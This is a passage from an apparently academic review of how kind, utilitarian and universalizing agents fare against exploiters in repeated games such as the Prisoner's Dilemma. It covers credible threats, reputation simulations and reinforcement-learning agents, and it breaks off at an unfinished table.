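Mixing equality with kindness makes the agent more vulnerable to unpredictable partners. A pure equality agent stops cooperating when it estimates that the partner's chance of cooperating is below one half. The mixed agent with β = 0.6 keeps cooperating until that estimate falls below one sixth. A partner who cooperates in a random fifth of rounds could therefore average 4.6 points a round and leave the agent with 0.6, less than the agent could guarantee by always defecting.

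Fixed weights also can't change with the situation. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) raises a similar objection to agents whose moral rewards have a fixed order of priority. Philosophers usually hold that a child's welfare can matter more than a promise in one situation and less in another, which a fixed order rules out.

### Two simulated societies

Two simulations model virtues in larger populations, where agents can do more than cooperate or defect. In the first, from *Ethics, Prosperity and Society* (Hegde, Agarwal and Rao, 2020), agents on a grid interact with their neighbours. Most interactions are a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent can cooperate to any degree. An agent that cooperates fully loses 2 units, and its partner gains 5. In about one interaction in twenty, an agent can instead give 20 units to a neighbour or steal 20 from one. Each "virtue agent"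 has a fixed level of ethics, which is its probability of giving rather than stealing.

News of a gift or theft reaches 80% of the population. In the standard setting, a gift raises the giver's reputation by 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with each agent who hears of it, and a theft lowers the thief's by 0.03. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents decide how far to cooperate with a partner by averaging the partner's reputation among their neighbours, giving more weight to neighbours they respect.

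Thieves did better at first, but with the standard reputation changes, the more ethical agents overtook them after 88 rounds of the simulation. This took 165 rounds when gifts and thefts changed reputations by only 0.006 and 0.008, respectively, and 54 rounds when the changes were 0.02 and 0.05. After 1,500 rounds, more ethical agents were much wealthier. The gap between the richest and poorest agents was around 4,000 units, compared with about 500 in a version without gifts or thefts.

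The donors in this society prosper because others know what they have done and treat them accordingly. The donors themselves cooperate less with partners who have a bad reputation, but they are less discriminating with gifts. An agent gives to the neighbour with the highest value of (opinion + 1)/(wealth + 1), so the best possible opinion counts for only twice as much as the worst. A despised thief with 2,000 units would receive a gift ahead of an admired donor with 6,000.

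Hegde and colleagues also added established strategies to the population, treating cooperation as giving and defection as stealing. Tit for tat players ended up richer on average than even the most ethical virtue agents, who gave 90% of the time and had better reputations. The simulation is good evidence that reputation can make generosity profitable, but weaker evidence that it would do so in a society where thieves can hide. The agents' levels of ethics were also fixed, so no thief could learn to build a false reputation by giving when the stakes were low and stealing when they were high.

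In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) let agents learn their virtues. His hundred agents live on an island and cross bridges each day to look for food, which grows on only one of four other islands at a time. On each trip out, an agent has a 10% chance of falling into the water, and it drowns unless another agent rescues it. A failed rescue kills both agents. Agents can also beg for food and ask where it is.

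Courage, generosity and honesty govern how agents respond to one another. Each virtue is a number from −1 to 1 that changes as the agent learns. An agent attempts a rescue if its courage exceeds the strength of the current, and it shares food with any beggar if its generosity is above zero. What the agents learn depends on the goal Stenseke gives them. Some populations seek only their own advantage. Others seek praise and avoid blame from the agents they have helped or refused. A third kind combines selfish and selfless goals, and a comparison group does not learn.

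Stenseke ran each version ten times for 1,000 days and compared deaths per day, divided by five for easier plotting. The selfish populations did worst, averaging 3.04, because nobody rescued anyone or shared food. The hybrid did best, at 1.84. Agents who learned from praise and blame averaged 2.22, only slightly better than the 2.45 of those who didn't learn. Stenseke attributes the small difference partly to praise, which encouraged agents to attempt reckless rescues and give away too much food. Among the agents who didn't learn, the most self-sacrificing tended to die before they could pass on their traits.

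The selfish populations became even deadlier, at 4.08, when agents could copy the virtues of a more successful agent with the same goal. The hybrid barely changed, at 1.80.

These results show that indiscriminate kindness can be wasteful even when nobody is trying to exploit it. They can't show how it fares against exploiters, because all agents in a run had the same kind of goal. Stenseke expects freeloaders to take advantage of selfless agents in a mixed population, but he did not test this.

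### Knowing when to be kind

Many virtue ethicists would deny that an agent that always cooperates is kind. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues, 2022) summarises Aristotle's view of a virtue as an excellence of character that enables someone to do the right thing in the right situation for the right reasons. On this view, a virtue lies between two extremes, as bravery lies between cowardice and recklessness. Stenseke's model similarly places generosity between selfishness and selflessness. On that scale, unconditional cooperation is extreme selflessness, so its losses to exploiters don't count against generosity.

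The fixed reward leaves out practical wisdom. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that two agents with the same dispositions can act differently because only one understands the situation. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "virtuous" AI assistant, drawn from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which states that "to act without deliberation is mechanical, not virtuous."

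A virtue should be stable, but presumably in its concern for other people, so unconditional cooperation isn't virtuous just because it never changes. Ghasemi and Crowley describe virtues as habits that persist when partners or incentives change, and unconditional cooperation meets that standard about as well as any rule could. But a doctor who gives every patient the same medicine is also consistent, and that doesn't make the doctor caring.

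A kind but more discerning player would probably begin by cooperating and treat an exploiter's first defection as a possible mistake. This patience sacrifices little, since each extra round of cooperation with a constant defector earns the player only 1 point less than defecting would. Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, earns an average of 8.1 points against a constant defector, compared with 10 for always defecting.

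An opponent can exploit any fixed allowance, however. As Axelrod notes, an opponent who knows it is facing tit for two tats can alternate defection with cooperation and never provoke a response. If the opponent starts by defecting, it can expect 40.5 points to the kind player's 14.2. A player with some judgement would notice after a few rounds that the defections were not accidents. It could then stop cooperating, explain why if the game allowed communication, and resume once the opponent had cooperated for a while.

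So far, such a player behaves much like one who cooperates only in return for cooperation. But its reason for refusing is different, and this affects what it does in other situations. A kind player refuses because further help would encourage the partner to exploit people. If the partner could not learn and would never meet anyone else, that reason would disappear, and the player might keep giving up 1 point so that the partner could gain 4. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, it might keep volunteering for a stubborn defector, since refusing would not change the defector's behaviour and would leave both of them with 0. Good judgement therefore protects a kind player from only some exploitation, because the player may knowingly accept a loss.

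It is hard to tell from one match whether an agent has this kind of judgement. *Functional Emotion Without Character* points out that two agents can read a situation differently and still act alike when their errors happen to coincide. Testing agents with different partners and incentives, as Ghasemi and Crowley propose, would help. After refusing an exploiter, a kind agent should be ready to cooperate with the next stranger, whereas an agent that had only learned to defect would probably keep defecting.

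## Rules that maximise total welfare

A utilitarian player tries to maximise the sum of both players' payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that sum is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. A utilitarian player that considers only the current round therefore always cooperates, because defecting would reduce the total from 6 to 5 against a cooperator and from 5 to 2 against a defector. It plays the same moves as the kind player, and a constant defector can exploit it just as fully.

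Unlike the kind player, though, a utilitarian has a reason to retaliate if doing so would raise later totals by more than it costs.

### What retaliation costs

Suppose a partner has defected in every round and the utilitarian defects once in return. The utilitarian gains 1 point and the partner loses 4, so the total for that round falls by 3. If the partner then cooperates for the rest of the game, each later round produces 6 points instead of 5. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). Retaliation that reforms the partner with probability p is therefore worthwhile only if

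pδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3.

If reform is certain, δ must be at least 0.75. At δ = 0.9 there are nine later rounds on average, so the chance of reform must be at least one third.

Punishment is harder to justify when the partner is stubborn. At δ = 0.9, two rounds of retaliation reduce total welfare by 5.7 points, and the reform that follows adds 8.1. Three rounds reduce it by 8.1, and the reform adds only 7.3. A utilitarian would therefore not start a punishment that needed three rounds to work, even if it were certain to succeed. A selfish player in the same position gains a point from every round of retaliation and can keep retaliating forever.

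The calculation changes if the partner will go on to meet other people, as in Axelrod's objection to unconditional cooperation. Suppose one round of retaliation has a one in ten chance of reforming the partner. Within the current match, that chance adds an expected 0.9 points to the total, less than the 3 points lost by retaliating. But if the partner's next opponent plays tit for tat and a reformed partner keeps cooperating, the two will produce 60 points between them, instead of the 23 that a constant defector and a tit for tat player produce. A one in ten chance of that gain adds another 3.7 points, so retaliation raises total welfare. A utilitarian who ignores third parties will therefore be too lenient to maximise total welfare.

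### Threats that altruists would not carry out

A threat can do less harm than retaliation, since nobody has to carry out a threat that works, but the partner has to believe it. In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) argued that altruism often makes people exploitable, and that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal. Alger and Weibull compare altruists to a loving parent who cannot credibly threaten a misbehaving child with even a mild punishment. They also cite people who save too little for old age because they expect others to help. Everyone would be better off if the helpers could commit themselves to refusing. Without such a commitment, altruists may take undesirable actions to discourage later exploitation, as Bernheim and Stark describe.

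Two full utilitarians don't need threats in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, points out that two players who want only to maximise their total payoff rank every outcome in the same order, so their interests never conflict. Conflict can return if each player gives the other's money slightly more weight than their own. In his example, each player can take or give way. If both take, they get $20 each, and if both give way, they get $19 each. If only one takes, that player gets $40 and the other nothing. Two players who put a weight of 0.55 on the other's money and 0.45 on their own will both give way, although each would prefer that both take.

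Most altruists care less about others than about themselves. To see when they can make a believable threat, suppose two players each give weight α to the other's payoff and play grim trigger, so that any defection leads to permanent mutual defection.

An altruist facing a cooperator gets a utility of 3 + 3α from cooperating and 5 from defecting. The altruist therefore needs no threat of retaliation to cooperate if α is at least 2/3 or, in general, at least (T − R)/(R − S).

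An altruist facing a defector gets 1 + α from defecting and 5α from cooperating. It is therefore willing to carry out a threat to defect only if α is at most 1/4, or in general at most (P − S)/(T − P).

If α is between 1/4 and 2/3, the threat of permanent mutual defection cannot sustain cooperation at any δ. Players in this range care too much about each other to carry out the punishment, but not enough to resist the temptation to defect. Below 1/4, altruism makes cooperation easier to sustain, because the δ required, (2 − 3α)/(4 − α), falls from 1/2 for selfish players to 1/3 at α = 1/4.

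Alger and Weibull obtain the same thresholds with payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0, double the ones used here, and show that the gap appears only when greed exceeds fear. With R raised to 8 and P to 4, cooperation needs no threat when α is at least 1/4, and the threat is credible when α is at most 2/3. These ranges overlap, so sufficiently patient altruists can cooperate at any level of altruism.

The same two numbers matter in a single round, when no punishment can follow. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studies altruists who don't know how altruistic their partner is and must act on a belief about it. With the payoffs used here, an altruist who thinks the partner will cooperate with probability q should cooperate if α is at least (1 + q)/(4 − q). This threshold rises from 1/4 when the altruist expects defection to 2/3 when it expects cooperation. The half-weight altruist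 therefore cooperates with a partner it thinks is less than two-thirds likely to cooperate, and defects against one it trusts more. In games where fear exceeds greed, Hashidate finds that expecting cooperation instead makes people more willing to cooperate, and that the same population can settle into either full cooperation or none.

### Threats that work better

Alger and Weibull analyse only grim trigger, and altruists in the middle range have a better threat. Suppose that after a defection the victim defects in every later round while the offender keeps cooperating. Two half-weight altruists would both stick to this. The victim gets a utility of 5 a round from defecting and would get 4.5 from cooperating. The offender gets 2.5 from cooperating and would get 1.5 from defecting too. A player who defects first gets 5 once and 2.5 in every later round, compared with 4.5 in every round of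 mutual cooperation, so cooperation holds if δ is at least 0.2.

| Altruism (α) | δ needed if the threat is permanent mutual defection | δ needed if the threat is a permanent exchange of roles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | the offender would refuse |
| 1/4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1/2 | no δ is enough | 0.20 |
| 2/3 or more | no threat needed | no threat needed |

If players use the better threat at each level of altruism, the patience they need falls steadily as altruism rises. Altruists dislike punishing by mutual defection because it lowers the total payoff by 4 points a round. Exchanging roles, so that the exploiter cooperates while the victim defects, lowers it by only 1 and gives the victim 5.

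A full utilitarian can use a shorter version against a selfish partner. After the partner defects, the utilitarian defects for one round while the partner cooperates, and then both return to cooperation. If the partner doesn't cooperate during the punishment, the utilitarian repeats it. As with tit for tat, a selfish partner at δ = 0.9 does slightly better by never defecting. The punishment round lowers total welfare by 1 point, from 6 to 5, whereas defecting on a persistent defector lowers it by 3.

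The utilitarian might still want to save that point by forgiving, but whether it should depends on what the partner would then expect. If the partner would take forgiveness as proof that the utilitarian never punishes, and would then defect forever, forgiving yields 6 + 45 = 51 points of total welfare and punishing yields 5 + 54 = 59. The threat to punish is then credible, and the two can cooperate in a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least 2/3. In another equilibrium, the partner always defects and the utilitarian always cooperates, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A utilitarian's vulnerability therefore depends partly on its reputation, because it has little reason to resist if everyone expects it to give in.

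### When breakdown is too comfortable

In other games, altruism can make cooperation harder even when the threat is credible. Alger and Weibull recalculate an example from Bernheim and Stark in which two players each own a good and decide how much of it to share. A player's material payoff is the fourth root of the product of the share it keeps of its own good and the share it receives of its partner's, so each wants some of both goods. Neither player can keep more than 99% of its own good. If both share half, each gets 0.71.

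In a single round, selfish players keep 99% and get 0.32, while altruists with α = 1/9 keep 90% and get 0.55. Altruism slightly reduces the temptation to keep too much, but it also leaves players much better off after cooperation breaks down, so the threat of a breakdown deters them less. Alger and Weibull report that this small degree of altruism raises the δ needed for equal sharing by 40%, but their formula gives an increase of about a third, from 0.25 to 0.33. At α = 1/2 the required δ is about 0.39. The requirement disappears only at α = 1, because full utilitarians share equally without any threat.

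More altruistic people seem to punish less. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) cites an experiment in which American students could contribute to a common fund and pay to punish those who contributed little. Students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent, on average, 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment. In a similar study of Russian adults, those who contributed more punished low contributors less.

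Hwang and Bowles modelled a group in which each member's concern for another has a fixed part, altruism (a), and a reciprocal part that depends on the other's contribution, with strength λ. Members punish anyone who contributes less than (λ − a)/(2λ) of the maximum. With λ = 0.5, purely reciprocal members (a = 0) punish anyone who gives less than half. The threshold falls to a quarter at a = 0.25 and to zero at a = 0.5, where members tolerate complete free riding. Over part of this range, contributions fall as altruism rises, because people give just enough to escape punishment.

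The model assumes that people punish because they want offenders to suffer, and the experiments support this. In one experiment, subjects paid to punish free riders even though the offenders would not learn of it until the game was over. A utilitarian has no such desire and would punish only for the effects. The finding that ordinary altruists punish less therefore shows that sympathy weakens anger, but it does not show how often someone who had calculated the benefits of deterrence would punish.

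### Deciding in advance to punish

If punishing seems too harmful when the time comes, a utilitarian could try to commit to it beforehand. Economists have studied a similar problem in the Samaritan's dilemma, where an altruist's readiness to help weakens other people's reasons to help themselves. The altruist gets the best result there only by acting before the selfish parties do, whereas in the case described by the rotten kid theorem, the altruist must act last. Dijkstra (2002), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, finds that acting first gives the best result only if a small change in a selfish person's action affects nobody else's payoff.

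That condition fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither moving first nor moving second helps a utilitarian in a single round. If it moves first, a selfish partner will defect whatever the utilitarian does. If it moves second, it will cooperate whatever the partner has done, and the partner, knowing this, will defect. The utilitarian needs to commit to a way of replying, such as tit for tat. A selfish partner who believed the commitment would cooperate throughout at δ = 0.9. Total welfare would be 60 instead of 50, and the utilitarian would never have to retaliate.

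A utilitarian would want the mildest commitment to punish that still sustains cooperation, but milder punishment requires a more patient partner. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that tit for tat needs a higher discount factor δ than grim trigger because it punishes a defection for only one round. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) looks for the least severe punishment that still supports an equilibrium when players can leave a partner and start again with a stranger.

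Rule consequentialism offers a moral basis for a commitment to retaliate. On this theory, an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Retaliating against defectors is one of those rules, so a rule consequentialist retaliates without having to show that it will do any good in the particular case.

Whether tit for tat produces more total welfare than unconditional cooperation depends on how many exploiters respond to it. At δ = 0.9, tit for tat raises total welfare from 50 to 60 against a selfish partner who learns to maximise their own payoff, but lowers it from 50 to 23 against a partner who always defects. Tit for tat is therefore the better rule only if at least 73% (27/37) of would-be exploiters are responsive. If fewer are, a utilitarian choosing a rule for these matches alone should prefer unconditional cooperation, even though it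 allows exploitation.

Retaliating once and then resuming cooperation, even if the partner keeps defecting, limits the damage when the partner will never change. But a selfish partner who knows this rule can pretend to be unchangeable, defect through the single round of retaliation and earn 46.4 points, compared with 30 from cooperating. To deter such partners, the utilitarian must be willing to keep punishing some people whom punishment will never improve.

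Many consequentialists object that it seems perverse to obey a rule meant to do good when everyone can see that breaking it would do more good. A rule consequentialist can reply that people who made such exceptions would lose the benefits of having others rely on the rule. This reply is convincing when partners can observe the agent's past conduct or inspect its instructions. But in an isolated, unobserved match against an incorrigible defector, the agent's commitment to the rule cannot change anyone's behaviour. Rule consequentialists can still require the agent to retaliate, but only if they give up the claim that each act should do the most good available.

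### Consequentialist conditional cooperation

A designer can build the commitment into a program. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) did this for video games in which cooperating takes many moves and a player may not see what its partner is doing. They trained one set of agents to maximise the sum of both players' rewards and another to maximise only their own. The finished agent follows the cooperative policy while its own accumulated reward is above a threshold and the selfish policy when that reward is below it.

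Peysakhovich and Lerer set the threshold slightly below what the agent would earn from mutual cooperation, to allow for bad luck. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a 10% allowance would put it at 2.7 points a round. A constant defector would push the agent's average below this at once and get 1 point a round from then on. A more careful exploiter could defect in a tenth of rounds and average 3.2 points to the agent's 2.7. The allowance therefore limits how much a partner can profitably exploit the agent. If the agent turns selfish, a partner can restore cooperation by making moves that raise the agent's reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize."

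Two long-run guarantees have been proved for games in which average rewards settle to a stable rate. With a cooperative partner, the agent eventually gets the full rewards of cooperation. A partner who keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold eventually gets no more than that partner would from mutual defection. The proof doesn't cover partners who want to do harm even when it lowers their own rewards.

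The first test was a game in which two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake. Young fish are worth 1 point. They swim to the other side, where they mature and are worth 3. Cooperating means leaving the young fish for the partner, whom the agent can't see. The agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

The second was a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2, so the two do best jointly when neither scores. In a riskier version, the player who concedes has a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared their agent with an earlier one of theirs, approximate Markov tit for tat, which estimates how much a partner can expect to gain from each move and punishes the partner once the total gets too high. In the table, the first number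 in each cell is for ordinary Pong and the second is for the risky version.

| Agent | Score against a copy of itself | Score against a defector, minus what another defector would get | What a partner gains by cooperating with it instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 0 / −0.7 | −18.4 / −23.6 | −12.3 / −12.8 |
| Always selfish | −5.9 / −5.8 | 0 / 0 | −18.4 / −22.6 |
| Consequentialist conditional cooperator | 0 / −0.2 | −4.6 / −12.2 | 3.3 / −5.7 |
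| Approximate Markov tit for tat | −1.6 / −3.6 | −5.2 / −3.1 | 2.6 / 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the new agent cooperated perfectly with its copy, lost a quarter as much to defectors as the purely cooperative agent did, and made cooperation the better choice for its partner. In the risky version, it was much less protected, and its partner did better by defecting. A defector can score many times before the agent suffers its first large loss, and by then much of the game is over. The older agent, which judged moves by their expected effects, was hardly affected.

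The agent is called "consequentialist" because it uses outcomes as evidence about its partner. It monitors only its own reward and punishes by switching to a policy that its designers trained to be selfish, so it isn't maximising total welfare when it punishes. Total welfare is used to define cooperation, while the designers build in the willingness to punish, which a utilitarian would have trouble arriving at by itself.

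The agents in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) also learn a cooperative and a defecting policy. Once a partner's apparent misconduct passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps, then clears the record and cooperates again. The fixed length prevents the endless punishment that makes grim trigger wasteful.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows that players can disagree about what counts as cooperation. In one of its games, two players get 4 and 1 if both choose one option, 2 each if both choose the other, and nothing if they choose differently. A utilitarian picks the first option, for a total of 5, and an egalitarian who wants to help the worse-off player picks the second. If one agent is built to enforce the utilitarian standard through punishment and the other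 the egalitarian standard, each can mistake the other's principles for defection. Stastny and colleagues got more cooperation from agents that could accept more than one standard. But a partner can exploit such agents by insisting on whichever standard favours it, and the researchers describe this trade-off between robust cooperation and exploitability as fundamental.

Other researchers have obtained cooperation without a welfare standard. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents that had learned to adapt to varied partners were vulnerable to extortion. When two agents that had learned to extort then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. The earlier *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reported a similar effect, but only when the training group also included simpler learners. Groups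 containing only agents that took their partners' learning into account remained in mutual defection.

### Does exploitation harm a utilitarian?

When a selfish partner exploits a utilitarian throughout a match at δ = 0.9, the utilitarian gets 30 points less than it would from mutual cooperation and the partner gets 20 more. A utilitarian counts only the combined total, which falls by 10 points to 50. If the partner would never have cooperated anyway, this is no loss, because the alternative was mutual defection and a total of 20. Extortion lowers the total by less than full exploitation does. The threefold extorter and its victim together average 5.64 points a round, only 0.36 below full cooperation, although the extorter takes nearly two thirds of the total.

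If the temptation payoff were 7, a utilitarian would welcome exploitation, because one-sided defection would produce a total of 7 and mutual cooperation only 6. Researchers usually exclude such cases by requiring that 2R exceed T + S. In the Volunteer's Dilemma used here, a second volunteer adds nothing to the total, so a utilitarian has no objection to always being the one who volunteers.

Much of the utilitarian's apparent softness towards exploiters comes from treating each point as an equal amount of welfare, whoever gets it. If the points were food or money, they would probably matter more to a player who had none. Suppose a player's welfare in each round is the square root of its points. Mutual cooperation then produces 3.46 units of welfare, exploitation 2.24 and mutual defection 2. Retaliating for a round reduces welfare by only 0.24, while reforming the partner adds 1.23 in every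 later round. At δ = 0.9, a 2% chance of reform is enough to justify retaliation, instead of the one-in-three chance that the raw points require.

The utilitarian may also need resources to do good later. Points lost to someone who uses them selfishly could have gone to people who needed them more, and a utilitarian who expected to use its share well would count that as a reason not to give in.

The loss may also fall on someone other than the player following the rule. Stastny and colleagues consider companies that train AI systems to negotiate for them. If such a system accepted a bad deal because the other side gained more than the company lost, it would meet its utilitarian standard, but the company would have good reason to complain.

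## Rules that ask what would happen if everyone did the same

A utilitarian counts the partner's points as well as its own. A universalizing agent, or *Homo moralis*, counts only its own, but it works out some of them as if its partner behaved the way it does. If the agent plays x and its partner plays y, the agent's utility is

u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x),

where π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y. The first term covers what the agent actually gets, and the second what it would get if its partner did the same. The weight κ (the Greek letter kappa) runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for a fully universalizing one, which Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, call *Homo kantiensis*.

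At κ = 1 the partner's strategy drops out of the formula, so the agent chooses the same way whoever it meets. In a repeated game, x can stand for a single move or a complete strategy, and how easily others can exploit the agent depends largely on which one the modeller chooses.

### Universalizing each move

Suppose first that the agent applies the formula to each move separately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its utilities are:

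| The universalizing agent's utility | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 3κ |
| Agent defects | 5 − 4κ | 1 |

The agent cooperates with a cooperator, even without any threat of punishment, if 3 ≥ 5 − 4κ, which requires κ to be at least 1/2, or in general (T − R)/(T − P). It is willing to defect against a defector only if 1 ≥ 3κ, so its threat to do so is credible only if κ is at most 1/3, or in general (P − S)/(R − S).

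An agent with κ = 0.4 falls between the two thresholds. Against a cooperator, it gets 3.4 from defecting and 3 from cooperating, so it defects. Against a defector, it gets 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates instead of punishing. Two such agents can't sustain cooperation by threatening permanent mutual defection, however patient they are. They can sustain it with the exchange of roles that works for altruists, in which the offender cooperates from then on while the victim defects. An agent that defects first then gets 3.4 once and 1.2 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round, so cooperation holds if δ is at least 2/11, or about 0.18.

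None of this helps against a constant defector, who won't accept a punishment. Any agent with κ above 1/3 cooperates with such a partner in every round and earns nothing. Raising κ makes the agent more reliable towards cooperators but no safer from defectors.

Universalizing agents fail in a narrower range than altruists do:

| In the Prisoner's Dilemma | Altruist's weight α | Universalizing agent's weight κ |
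|---|---|---|
| Credible threat of permanent mutual defection | up to 1/4 | up to 1/3 |
| Neither a credible threat nor unforced cooperation | between 1/4 and 2/3 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Cooperation without a threat | 2/3 or more | 1/2 or more |

In their 2017 comparison, Alger and Weibull instead conclude that when greed (g = T − R) exceeds fear (f = P − S), moralists with any κ can sustain cooperation if they are patient enough, while some altruists cannot. Their formulas contradict this. With m = R − P, cooperation without a threat requires κ ≥ g/(g + m), and a credible threat requires κ ≤ f/(f + m). When g exceeds f, the first threshold is higher than the second, so moralists with κ between the two can neither cooperate without a threat nor threaten credibly. With the payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0 from their example, this gap runs from 1/3 to 1/2. They also write that some moralists can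 never cooperate when fear exceeds greed, but the gap disappears in that case.

The verbal comparison is wrong, because the formulas it contradicts follow directly from the utilities. A weaker version of the claim is still true. Whenever greed exceeds fear, the moralists' gap lies inside the altruists' gap, so moralists have an advantage but not a guarantee.

Moralists sometimes need more patience than altruists to sustain cooperation. With a weight of 0.1, two moralists need a δ of 0.444, while two altruists need 0.436. The difference is larger in the sharing game from the previous section, where moralists with a weight of one half need a δ of about 0.44 and altruists about 0.39. In that game, both morality and altruism can make cooperation harder to sustain.

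These thresholds also assume that players cannot randomise between moves. Against a cooperator, a moralist with κ = 0.6 prefers cooperating to defecting, but it prefers defecting occasionally to always cooperating. This is because it imagines both players defecting occasionally at random, which they would usually do in different rounds. If players can randomise, the thresholds in Alger and Weibull's 2013 paper apply. With the payoffs used here, these are 1/4 and 2/3, the same as for altruists. When κ is between these thresholds, two moralists playing a single round each cooperate with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), which is 3/7 at κ = 0.4.

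Gouri Suresh and Studtmann (2025), in *Angels and devils on our shoulders*, object to fixing κ in advance because an agent whose preferences already determine how moral it will be has no moral choice to make. In their model, players choose both a moral principle and a move. In a single-round game where players can contribute to a common fund, they choose between universalizing and selfishness. In the symmetric equilibrium they randomise, and cooperation rises at a diminishing rate as the factor that multiplies contributions increases. The model therefore produces partly moral behaviour without a preset degree of morality.

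### Going first

The willingness to cooperate with a defector is a weakness in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can be useful in other games.

| Weight κ at which the agent… | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Volunteer's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates with a cooperator | 1/2 or more | any | 2/5 or more |
| cooperates with a defector | above 1/3 | above 1/5 | any |

In the Stag Hunt, an agent with κ above 1/5 hunts stag even if it expects its partner to hunt hare. Two such agents can't get stuck hunting hare, though two selfish players can. Alger and Weibull show the same effect in a larger group choosing between two conventions. Matching someone on the better convention gives a payoff of a, and matching on the worse one gives b. Moralists abandon the worse convention if κ is above b/a, but altruists stick to it however altruistic they are, because switching alone would help nobody.

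If the better convention has four times the payoff, a person with κ just above 0.25 will switch even if no one else does, and one with κ = 0.1 will switch once about 13% of the others have. Selfish people switch once 20% have, so if a fifth of the population is moral enough to switch first, everyone else may follow.

The first people to follow such a rule do worse until others join them. In a Stag Hunt, an agent that hunts stag with a partner who never will gets 0 points a round when it could have had 1. A lone moralist can also leave others worse off, because those who keep the old convention have one fewer partner who makes the same choice as they do.

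Alger and Weibull's 2013 paper gives another example, suggested by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which ignoring what others do leaves both players worse off. Two players earn points only if they choose different moves, 2 for the one who picks A and 1 for the one who picks B. A visitor arrives in a country where everyone picks A, so the locals earn nothing when they play each other. A selfish visitor picks B, which gives the local 2 points and the visitor 1. A fully universalizing visitor chooses at random, because that would be best if both players did it. On average the local then gets 1 point and the visitor gets half a point, so the locals would rather meet the selfish visitor.

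### Universalizing a whole strategy

An agent that asks "what if everyone did x?" about one move at a time never considers a rule such as "cooperate with those who cooperate". To consider such a rule, it has to let x be a complete strategy and ask how well that strategy would do against itself.

At δ = 0.9, always cooperating earns 30 against itself. Tit for tat and grim trigger also earn 30 against themselves, because neither retaliates unless someone defects. A fully universalizing agent is therefore indifferent between the three. Against a constant defector, however, unconditional cooperation earns 0 and the other two earn 9 each. Asking what would happen if everyone followed a rule doesn't test whether the rule is robust against exploiters, because everyone in the imagined world follows the same rule. It does rule out always defecting, which earns only 10 against itself.

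The same thing happens in the ultimatum game, where two players bargain over a sum of money. Alger and Weibull define a strategy there as an offer to make in one role and a smallest offer to accept in the other. Two fully universalizing players always split the money evenly. But if everyone offers half, a minimum of zero gives the same result as a minimum of one half, so both pass the test. They give different results only when a proposer offers less than half.

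Universalizing doesn't guarantee equal treatment over time either. In a repeated version of Rubinstein's game, Alger and Weibull found that taking turns was one of the best strategies to universalize. With more than two rounds, any other sequence of the two uneven outcomes did equally well, once chance had settled who went first. One player could even get the better share every time, because each had the same chance of being that player at the start. They conjecture that turn-taking would be the only solution if extra points were worth less to a player who already had many and the game might end early.

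An agent with κ below 1 also weighs its actual payoff, which breaks the tie between the strategies when it expects a defector. The table compares the two ways of applying the formula for an agent with κ = 0.4 that expects a constant defector.

| Strategy | Utility if it universalizes each move | Utility if it universalizes the strategy | Points it actually earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 12 | 12 | 0 |
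| Tit for tat | 10.2 | 17.4 | 9 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With the same κ and the same partner, the agent that universalizes each move prefers to cooperate forever, while the agent that universalizes the strategy prefers tit for tat. The second agent would choose tit for tat at any κ between 1/21 and 1. The selfish part of its utility protects it, since the moral part is 30 for both cooperative strategies.

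Alger and Weibull's 2017 paper treats universalizing each move and universalizing the whole strategy as equivalent, and adds up the utilities of the separate rounds. This works for strategies that don't depend on the partner's moves, but not for tit for tat. Against a constant defector, tit for tat cooperates once and then defects. If both players made those moves, each would get 3 points for the first round and 9 for the rest, or 12 altogether. If both players used tit for tat, each would get 30, because neither would ever defect.

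A maxim can also cover a particular situation, such as "defect against someone who has just defected". If everyone followed this maxim when a partner defected, selfish partners who adapt would learn to cooperate, and the maxim would pass the test easily. If everyone forgave instead, those partners would keep defecting. Here the test favours the more robust rule, but only because it includes an assumption about how people who don't follow the rule will behave.

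### Adding mistakes and defectors

Letting people make mistakes makes the imagined world more realistic. Suppose two players follow the same strategy and one defects by accident. The table gives their average total from that round on, and what each strategy earns against a constant defector. In the last row, the player who made the mistake accepts one round of retaliation without retaliating in turn.

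| Strategy | Average if everyone follows it, no mistakes | Average after one mistake | Own total against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
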